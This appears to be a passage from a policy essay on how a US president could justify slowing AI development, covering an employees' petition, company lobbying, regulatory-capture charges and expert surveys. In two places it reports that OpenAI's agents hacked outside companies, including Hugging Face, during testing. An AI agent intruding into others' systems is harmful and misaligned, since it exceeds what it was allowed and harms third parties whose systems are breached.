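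His proposal would give a Republican president something to offer worried voters without breaking the leadership pledge. Making companies liable for harm to children was the only AI position that helped candidates of both parties in the Institute for Family Studies' experiment. But liability works best when victims can identify who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. It would do much less to prevent a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate.

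### When the companies ask for limits

Sacks was responding to an industry that had started to ask for restraint. *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' petition published on 28 July 2026, warned that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately. It initially had more than 1,100 signatures. Senior signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

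Those tools would include ways to verify that companies and countries had slowed down, but the employees didn't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, but wanted the option of one later. A president could cite the petition to justify research on verification, but citing it to justify an immediate halt would go beyond what it asks for.

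In September Amodei went further, publishing an essay that argued for slowing AI development and proposed a three-part plan to regulate the industry. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Other insiders were more alarmed than their employers. Pachocki wrote that no company had made enough progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at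 more than 10 percent.

The industry's political spending does not yet match these statements. OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' petition while its president was financing Leading the Future. Bores charged that technology companies had long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A leader who relied on the executives' public support could find the companies' lobbyists opposing the law itself.

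### New information or self-interest

In the military experiments, presidents who backed down lost little or nothing if they could cite new information and expert agreement. Warnings from AI companies might seem to provide both. They come from people who know the technology well and would apparently lose money by slowing down, which usually makes a warning more believable.

Critics on the left and right doubt that AI companies would lose from a slowdown or regulation. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every company slowed down together, the leader might stay ahead. Expensive approval rules could also keep out smaller competitors. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) opposes Trump's hands-off approach but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the alternative. The conservative site Townhall published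 *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

Axios reported that Sacks later described Amodei's more detailed November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation to serve their own interests. The charge is plausible for some rules, such as a licence that only the largest companies could afford. It is weaker against the employees' petition, because the signatories worked for rival companies that can't all gain from freezing their current positions. Sacks's suggestion that worried companies simply slow down doesn't solve their problem. Each can pause briefly, as OpenAI did after its agents hacked outside companies, but a long pause would leave its competitors free to continue.

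An executive can sincerely fear AI and also prefer the remedy that suits the company. Voters can forgive a president for changing course without deciding which motive is stronger, but opponents will encourage them to suspect that the slowdown mainly serves the companies. A president could reduce that suspicion by combining the slowdown the companies requested with rules they dislike, such as compulsory audits.

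Independent experts would be more convincing messengers, but surveys show that they only partly agree with one another. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared the views of 1,013 American AI experts with those of the public in 2024. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. But 56 percent of the experts and 58 percent of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

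Experts agree less about the pace of AI progress. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found that respondents disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly supported giving safety research higher priority. That survey and Pew's are both old for a fast-moving field, and researchers may have become more cautious since. On this evidence, a president could truthfully say that experts wanted stronger rules, but not that they had agreed on a slowdown.

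The president might do better to cite events. Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July, detected and contained the intrusion itself and told the police before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. People can believe the attack happened without trusting an AI executive's motives. The news hardly changed opinion on the pace of AI, but it could help a president explain to people who already wanted a slowdown why the promise to dominate AI no longer made sense.
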